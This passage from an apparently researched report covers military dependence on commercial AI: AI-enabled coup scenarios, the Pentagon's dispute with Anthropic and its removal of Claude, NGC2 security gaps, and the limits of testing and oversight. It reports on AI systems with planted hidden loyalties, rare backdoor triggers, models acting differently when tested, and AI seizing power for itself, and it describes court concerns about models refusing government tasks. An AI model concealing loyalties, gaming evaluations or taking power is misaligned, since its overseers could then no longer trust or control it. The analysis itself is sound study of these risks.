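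Europeans disagree about how much of this software to buy from Palantir. Critics worry that Washington could obtain the data or order the company to end the service, while Palantir says its customers control their own data. France's defence ministry commissioned a data platform called Artemis.IA from the French companies Thales and Atos, but the country's domestic intelligence agency has used Palantir since 2016. Even the American government lacks full control over the software it buys from American companies. The Brennan Center warns that reliance on privately owned technology limits the Pentagon's ability to see how its most sensitive systems work, and an ally that buys the same software is unlikely to see more.

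### Rulers who need fewer people

The public learned about the calls stored on Azure because people who knew about the project talked to journalists. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 signed an open letter refusing to take part in spying on Palestinians. Neither ended the surveillance, but both were possible because the army needed people who might object.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the need for other people has limited rulers throughout history. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, leak it or change sides. AI that could do their work would remove that limit. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) had raised the narrower possibility that authoritarian regimes would use autonomous weapons to suppress opposition at home.

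Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more advanced than that of 2025, including systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and cyber-attack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

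A robot could be trained to refuse illegal orders, but it would then have to judge what is legal, perhaps while a general insists that the robot is wrong. Military AI systems now follow instructions and leave legal judgments to their operators. Many commanders would be reluctant to change that, because the robot could also refuse legal orders by mistake.

An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army while secretly advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this. The company's AI systems could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build, until the armed forces bought one. They concede that current AI deception is basic and easy to discover, and that putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow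 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty in small test models and found that questioning the models rarely exposed it, but checking the training data did.

In the scenario closest to existing military software, which requires no robots, a few plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on. They use it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so nobody resists. Real coups have succeeded in a similar way, because other forces did not intervene. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981.

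For now, armed forces still need people in almost every part of their work. They approve Maven's targets, load the guns and repair the drones, and any of them can refuse. But the check can weaken long before AI replaces everyone. Suppose each person who handles an illegal order has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. Among *n* people, the chance that at least one exposes it is

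1 − 0.995ⁿ.

The chance that at least one person refuses is almost 100 percent among 2,000 people, the size of the targeting staff in the 2003 Iraq war, and just under 10 percent among the 20 people who did comparable work with Maven. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but in reality one refusal may encourage or frighten the rest. A commander can also find 20 loyal officers more easily than 2,000.

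*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues partly explain this by noting that court cases against monopolies often take years and that governments accept less scrutiny in a crisis. These are good reasons to expect correction to come late. The claim that it might never come depends on AI systems that could keep a ruler in power indefinitely, which is the most speculative part of the argument.

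*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that a regime cannot imprison or frighten an AI agent, so "machine loyalty" would be no loyalty at all, and that automation would leave the regime with more unemployed and angry citizens. The first argument seems weak, because a machine can obey without feeling loyalty, and one without fear or conscience may suit a tyrant well. But he would have to trust the engineers who maintain it, and he would need their cooperation as he once needed his generals'. The second argument is stronger while the regime still needs workers, because they can strike.

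A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post presenting the paper, notes that a plotter could not easily use people to control his AI systems, because most people would oppose his plan. The systems might seize power and keep it for themselves. That risk should deter a careful plotter, though not one who overestimates his control.

Rose Hadshar, one of the paper's three authors, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Qureshi reports her view that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could all continue on paper but gradually lose most of their effect, because the people with the best AI would no longer need anyone else's labour.

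Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An alliance that shares one platform for interoperability moves away from using several suppliers. Most of these safeguards also rely on legislatures, courts and voters in the country that controls the AI. One reader in the discussion was even more worried about everyone outside that country, who would have no say in how its government used AI, with or without a coup. Palestinians in the West Bank are already in that position, since the Israeli army records their calls and they cannot vote in Israeli elections.

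## How dependent have armed forces become?

Buying AI from several suppliers also protects an armed force if it loses one of them. In 2026 the US military removed Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems while fighting a war with Iran. The removal is the best public evidence of how long an armed force needs to replace AI that it uses in combat.

### A dispute over two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with these limits in force, the Pentagon awarded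 Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a company or accept Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

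The official's worry is reasonable, since a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers during an operation. But the two limits were terms in a contract, and no one disputed in court that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As the California court later pointed out, these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential. The threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude is also a sign of dependence, because a department with an equally good substitute would have little reason to use force. Hegseth nevertheless told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

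On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

### Seven months to replace one model

The military kept using Claude in the war. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off its Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If the 38-day strike campaign began on the first day of the war, it ended on 6 April, before the Pentagon could have started the move by his estimate.

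Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending its use of Anthropic's products, and its staff lost access to the models by the end of that week. This suggests that parts of the military depended on Claude in a way the Treasury did not. But the Treasury wasn't fighting a war, and the Pentagon's longer deadline gave its staff less reason to hurry.

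On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for moving work off Anthropic's AI, which ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

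On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The same statement appears in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, according to the BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

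If Claude was still running inside Maven in late September, Michael was wrong about Maven. The BBC's sources are clear that the Pentagon was still using Claude somewhere, but the BBC's report does not date its use in Maven as precisely. The sources may have been describing how Maven worked earlier in the year, or some users may have kept access after Michael's staff counted the job as finished. Michael had an interest in showing that the order had worked, and many of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may not have seen every system. Some use of Claude therefore probably continued until about the end of September, but the date of its removal from Maven remains in dispute.

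Michael's 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the 10 percent that hadn't moved could still have included the one most analysts used.

The removal took 220 days, a little over seven months, from Trump's order to the Pentagon's announcement. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, had predicted that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The Pentagon may have certified the new models faster than usual, or some may already have been partway through the process. If it did speed up certification, the public can't tell whether it cut paperwork or tests.

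The seven-month figure also describes a fairly orderly replacement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had already delivered, so staff could keep using Claude while they set up replacements. A force that discovered an enemy had compromised its model would have to disconnect it at once and work without it until a replacement was ready.

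It is unclear whether the change made the military's work better or worse. In March an IT contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both could be right, since the models changed in those six months. But neither statement is a test result, and Grok's speed does not help analysts if its answers are wrong.

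### What two courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising its views, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

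The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she found the wider punishment unlawful and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

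The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. It applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

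Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. His opinion noted that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. The California order describes one such case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. In a military operation, however, a refusal could get soldiers killed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

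The two courts disagreed about retaliation, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that a delivered model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update Claude, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before operational use. The D.C. Circuit was concerned about training, when the supplier shapes what the model will refuse. A customer can safely keep an old copy for some time, but to get a better one, it must accept whatever the supplier trained into it or find the problem in testing. A malicious supplier could abuse that power, though neither court found that Anthropic had.

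Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. The lawyers writing in National Law Review add that the government could now designate a software company just because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

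Their point also applies to Anthropic's replacements. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their own models too, so the Pentagon has only moved this power to other companies. The Pentagon does have better contract terms now, since a memo Hegseth issued in January requires every AI contract to permit "any lawful use". Those terms give it a legal remedy if a model refuses an order, but they don't prevent the refusal.

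Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

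The D.C. Circuit had also refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Courts are likely to show similar deference in other wars, so neither a supplier that loses a military contract nor the officers who were using its product can count on a quick order to restore it.

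### Where Claude was hidden

A language model is harder to remove when people have used it to build parts of their systems than when they only type questions into it. Two people told Military Times that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other parts of the Pentagon also used the tool widely to write software.

If a military loses access to Claude, the effect on a program depends on how the program uses it. Ordinary code that Claude wrote will keep running, although developers may struggle to repair it if they relied on Claude to explain it. A program that queries Claude every time it runs will stop working until somebody connects another model. Carefully worded prompts are more troublesome, because they may still work with the new model but produce slightly different output. Suppose a workflow prompts the model for the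 location of each suspected launcher and plots the answer on a map. If the new model gives the easting and northing in the opposite order, the map may show the launcher in the wrong place without an error message.

The department also had to find Claude in its contractors' products. The order covered all defence contracts, and National Law Review asks whether it would apply to a contractor's accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because they can't tell which uses the order prohibits.

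Ideally an organisation would have a list of such connections before it needed one. On 2 March, three days after the ban, managers at the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon persuaded the D.C. Circuit that a "clean break" was better than reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. That is a sensible argument for a general ban, but it also suggests that the Pentagon had no complete list of where it used Claude.

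Some of the dependence was habit. An official told Military Times that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large data sets that Claude used to do. Those tasks therefore had a fallback, though nobody has published how much longer the work takes that way. Other users delayed the change or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. They had been using it for two years at most, so many of them must have remembered how to work without it. A force that removes a model after ten years of use will have fewer people who remember.

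### The systems that Maven replaced

The Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven but kept Maven, so its experience with Claude is weak evidence of how it would manage without Maven itself. Maven does work that once took "six, eight, ten" separate systems, in Stanley's words. If the Pentagon lost or distrusted Maven, it might want some of those systems back.

The Pentagon hasn't published a list of these programs or said which ones still run. Those at either end of the process have probably survived, because Maven reads from databases that other agencies maintain and sends fire orders to equipment that the artillery already had. The programs most likely to have disappeared are those in the middle, which staff used for comparing detections, matching weapons to targets and passing the results along.

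Restoring one of these programs would require a valid licence and security approval, and Saunders's estimate suggests that the approval alone could take many months. The program would also need data feeds in a format it could read. Some records, such as analysts' corrections to Maven's labels, may never have existed outside Maven.

It would also need people who know how to use it. Suppose a headquarters replaces a third of its staff each year and teaches the newcomers only Maven. After four years, the share who have ever used the older systems is

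(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20.

In a targeting cell of 20 people, that is four. They might teach the others, but the older process needed about a hundred times as many people, so the army would first have to find and train the extra staff.

Maven's supporters can fairly answer that the old systems were slow, and that keeping all of them would waste money and give an enemy more software to attack. It would probably be better to keep only the few that a headquarters couldn't fight without, but the Pentagon would first have to identify them.

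### Why a second model helps less than expected

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. He was presumably referring to classified work, because the unclassified GenAI.mil portal already offered Gemini. His reason was that a single model might fall behind its competitors. Another good reason to avoid relying on one model is that any model may stop working.

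Suppose a model is unavailable 2 percent of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If a headquarters has two such models and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at the same time 0.04 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.02), or about three and a half hours a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures disable both models 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percent of the time. The remaining failures leave each model unavailable 1.8 percent of the time, and they coincide by chance 0.018 × 0.018 ≈ 0.03 percent of the time. Both models are therefore unavailable about 0.23 percent of the time, nearly six times as much as in the independent case.

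In general, if *p* is the share of time that one model is unavailable and *b* is the share of its failures with a common cause, the two are unavailable together for a share of

*bp* + [(1 − *b*)*p*]².

| Arrangement | Time with no working model | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 175 |
| Two models, independent failures | 0.04% | 3.5 |
| Two models, a tenth of failures shared | 0.23% | 20 |
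| Three models, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.20% | 18 |
| Two models, half of failures shared | 1.01% | 88 |
| Two models, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.06% | 5 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third model prevents only about three hours of outage a year, because the shared failures would disable it too. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth prevents about 15 hours without buying another model. These figures are illustrative, since the Pentagon hasn't published how often its models fail or why.

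Two companies' models could fail together for several reasons. They may share a cloud data centre or a type of chip. In Maven, they also share Palantir's platform, so if the platform fails, an analyst may be unable to reach any model. Two models trained on the same mistaken web pages may also give the same wrong answer.

Several suppliers could also object to the same order. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other vendors had never raised the same concerns. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their employers have not refused the Pentagon's terms, but companies that recruit from the same small group of engineers may face similar protests over the same war.

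A second model also has to be ready to do the first one's work. Michael said that ChatGPT and Grok "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If one unit builds its workflows around ChatGPT and another around Grok, each unit still depends on a single supplier even though the Pentagon has two.

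## Why are these systems hard to audit?

Before a unit builds its work around a new AI model, someone other than its users should find out how the model behaves. Nobody can tell this from reading its code, so an auditor has to test it, and tests prove less than people often assume. If a strike later goes wrong, an auditor also has to find out what the system did. Conventional software may not keep proper records, and without them the auditor can't reconstruct what happened.

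Poor record-keeping is an ordinary engineering fault with known remedies. In 2025, the US Army found a serious case in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new battlefield network.

### NGC2 and the missing log

In July 2025 the Army awarded a team led by Anduril $99.6 million to deliver a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to the 4th Infantry Division over 11 months. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) divides the system into four layers called transport, infrastructure, data and applications. These are roughly the radio links, the computers, the shared information and the programs that soldiers open on a tablet.

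On 5 September, seven weeks after the announcement, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed an internal memo saying the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. The Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* describes the memo, which Breaking Defense obtained first. Any authorised user of the system could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some third-party applications. One of these had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Code scanners raise many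 false alarms, so some of these may not be real vulnerabilities.

For an auditor, the missing log is the worst of these faults. If the truck under the trees disappears from the division's map, an analyst may have deleted it, an application may have merged it with another vehicle, or an intruder may have removed it. A log would show which account or program changed the record and when. Without one, the auditor can't tell which of these happened, and she would have to suspect everyone with a login because any user could open anything.

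In Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, a partner of Anduril, said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army sort and fix the problems. In Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025), he said many fixes took only days or weeks and he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities.

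Anduril has a point, since a prototype that is a few weeks old will have gaps and officials are supposed to find and record them. But soldiers were also using the system for live artillery fire. At the end of September, Anduril advertised that they had fired 26 howitzer missions with it in Colorado, each within seconds, while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. People on the range could see the difference in speed, but they could not have seen whether the system kept a log.

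No later assessment from Chiulli's office appears to be public, so the public mostly has to take the word of the Army and its suppliers that the fixes worked. The Brennan Center accepts that the Army has apparently mitigated the problem, but asks whether other military systems have similar flaws. In Congress, a version of the 2026 defence authorisation act would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until there was sufficient evidence that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

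The Army nevertheless expanded the program. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in May 2026 under cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for every unit, including the division where Lockheed Martin had been testing a parallel version. The work falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A single data layer gives auditors one place to look, but a fault in its records would affect every unit that uses it.

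About 10,000 soldiers then tried NGC2 for ten days in late July at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. Army officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers get it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* does not report what the investigators concluded or whether this happened at Fort Irwin.

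The quarantine indicates progress. In September 2025 the Army could not see what its users were doing, and within a year it could at least see when a program misbehaved. But such tools compare a program with its normal behaviour, so they may miss one that has misbehaved since it was installed.

Some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use the tablets. Equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). The title quotes the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis. The Army plans to send the core parts of NGC2 to more units and has requested $4 billion for 2027.

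Lost connections also make auditing harder. A tablet that is cut off has to store its own records and send them later. If it doesn't, the log will have gaps when jamming was heaviest, and investigators will probably ask about those times.

### What a test can prove

If NGC2 or Maven kept a perfect log, an auditor could find out which image a classifier used when it labelled a truck as a launcher, and which officer approved the strike. She still wouldn't know why the classifier produced that label or how it would label the next truck.

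These systems are harder to audit than conventional programs because they don't contain decision rules that an auditor can read. If a conventional program recommends batteries by excluding any that are more than 24 kilometres from the target, an auditor can read that rule and know how it applies to every target on the map. A classifier that identifies launchers instead contains millions of numbers, and a large language model contains billions, which training adjusted until the outputs were mostly right. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

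Auditors therefore rely heavily on trials. If a model makes an error with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.03 percent. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour that Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven, that would mean about seven errors a day.

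Rare triggers are harder to find. Suppose a model works well except on one input in a million, such as a particular pattern of paint on a vehicle's roof. The chance of meeting that input at least once in *n* random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

which is under 10 percent for 100,000 tests.

| Trials, all without failure | Error rate still possible | Errors a day at 1,000 recommendations an hour | Chance that a one-in-a-million trigger would have appeared |
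|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 72 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 7 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.7 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.07 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 95% |

At 24,000 recommendations a day, such a trigger would occur by chance about once every six weeks. A force could easily miss the fault in testing and first encounter it in the second month of a war. Someone who had planted the fault would know the trigger and would not have to wait for it to occur by chance.

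A computer can easily run a million trials, but somebody must also know the right answer to each one. If it takes ten minutes to establish what a photograph shows, 10,000 cases would take one person working full time about ten months, and a million would take more than 80 years.

The trials also need to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the 10,000 pictures come from 100 drone flights, and the classifier tends to get all the pictures from one flight right or all of them wrong because the light and landscape are the same. The test then amounts to only about 100 trials, and the true error rate may be as high as 3 percent, or about 700 errors a day.

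An average can also hide poor performance in a particular condition. If only 100 of 10,000 independent trials take place in snow, even a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of 3 percent in snow. Weather can make a large difference, as Maven's 2024 results showed.

AI does not have to be proven perfect before it is used. An error rate of 0.03 percent would be far below that of the human analysts in the same 2024 data. Testers can also find failures much more efficiently than by random sampling if they deliberately choose difficult cases, such as snow, decoys and odd camouflage. However, this depends on guessing which odd inputs matter, and the results don't measure how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A good test program therefore needs both random samples and deliberately difficult cases.

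### Obstacles that more trials won't remove

Secrecy limits who can audit these systems. The most realistic test cases are images and reports from real operations, and many of them are classified. University researchers, who find many of the faults in commercial models, generally can't see this classified material. Auditors with security clearance can, but they need a secure room and permission for each set of files.

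Suppliers' secrecy also makes these systems hard to audit. The Brennan Center warns that proprietary targeting algorithms are difficult to inspect for hidden biases, such as a tendency to mistake civilians for military targets. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with planted loyalties indicated that training data may be the most useful thing for an auditor to see, but companies tend to guard it closely. Without it, an auditor will have difficulty checking for the kind of supplier influence that worried the D.C. Circuit.

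A government could write better access into its contracts if it employs people who know what to ask for. Federal officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had trouble finding data scientists and other experts to evaluate companies' AI proposals. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also reports that the agencies GAO spoke with didn't regularly collect and share lessons from earlier purchases.

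Updates make test results outdated. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and its developers ship changes and security patches continuously. Forty applications form 780 pairs, and a change to one could affect how it works with the other 39. An army can freeze a model, as the Pentagon could with the copies of Claude it had already received, but it can't safely freeze all the software around the model, because delaying a security patch until a full audit is finished would leave a known vulnerability open.

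Auditors can save time by running the same cases on each new version. But if a supplier has seen the cases, its engineers may tune the model to pass them, and a high score will then be weak evidence of how well the model handles new pictures. Auditors therefore need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, and working out the right answer for each new case takes about ten minutes.

An enemy also changes what the model has to recognise. The calculation above applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If every launcher in the tests stood in the open or under trees, the tests don't show how well the model recognises launchers hidden inside timber lorries, and an enemy who learns this will start hiding them there. Car brakes are easier to test because nobody changes the roads to defeat them. Armed forces can assign a team to play the enemy and try new tricks, which is more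 useful than repeating old cases, but that team may not think of the trick the real enemy chooses.

Researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Many of these difficulties require experienced testers who do not work for the program they are testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for this purpose in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and a failed anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

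On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. In his memo, he also predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

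Duplicate tests cost money, and soldiers waiting for a useful system have to fight without it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But in August 2026 members of the congressional armed services committees complained that the department had still not justified the reorganisation, and asked who had calculated the savings. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), was written by critics of the reorganisation, though most of its figures come from GAO.

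The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while its oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173. The number of programs per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six, not counting military staff. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they did not know. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

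The reorganisation also made it harder for staff to get information. They lost access to central test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less of the secure space needed for classified work. Auditors can't begin auditing a system like Maven without a secure room, because its data is largely secret.

New systems may also bypass the office through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast Pentagon route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests, though no case is documented. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such projects.

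Outsiders can now also see less of the results. The lawmakers wrote that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. These reports showed the public which major weapons had serious deficiencies.

In December 2025, GAO had recommended a different way to save time: involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds with regular user feedback. This would suit software that changes every week. GAO said the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The lawmakers said in August that the department had not yet addressed any of them.

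### Who watches the Pentagon's AI

The Pentagon also has an office dedicated to overseeing AI, the Responsible AI Division. It promotes six principles from a deputy secretary's 2021 memo, including testing and continuous monitoring. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

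Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The full number may be higher, since the Pentagon's research and engineering branch estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 percent of what the armed services are developing in AI and some other fields, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both figures come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026.

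GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which help identify targets or process surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

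The number of teams that had identified risks is not worrying in itself, because a team that reports none may not have looked for any. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent 378. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that plans to keep a log and check results would normally know of those plans.

Another weakness is that the division belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is in charge of Maven and whose job is to speed up the use of AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office under the research and engineering branch, which took over authorising Maven in 2026. The people who promote the system, approve it and oversee its responsible use therefore all answer to the same under secretary. They may all be conscientious, but a proper audit needs somebody whose career doesn't depend on the program.

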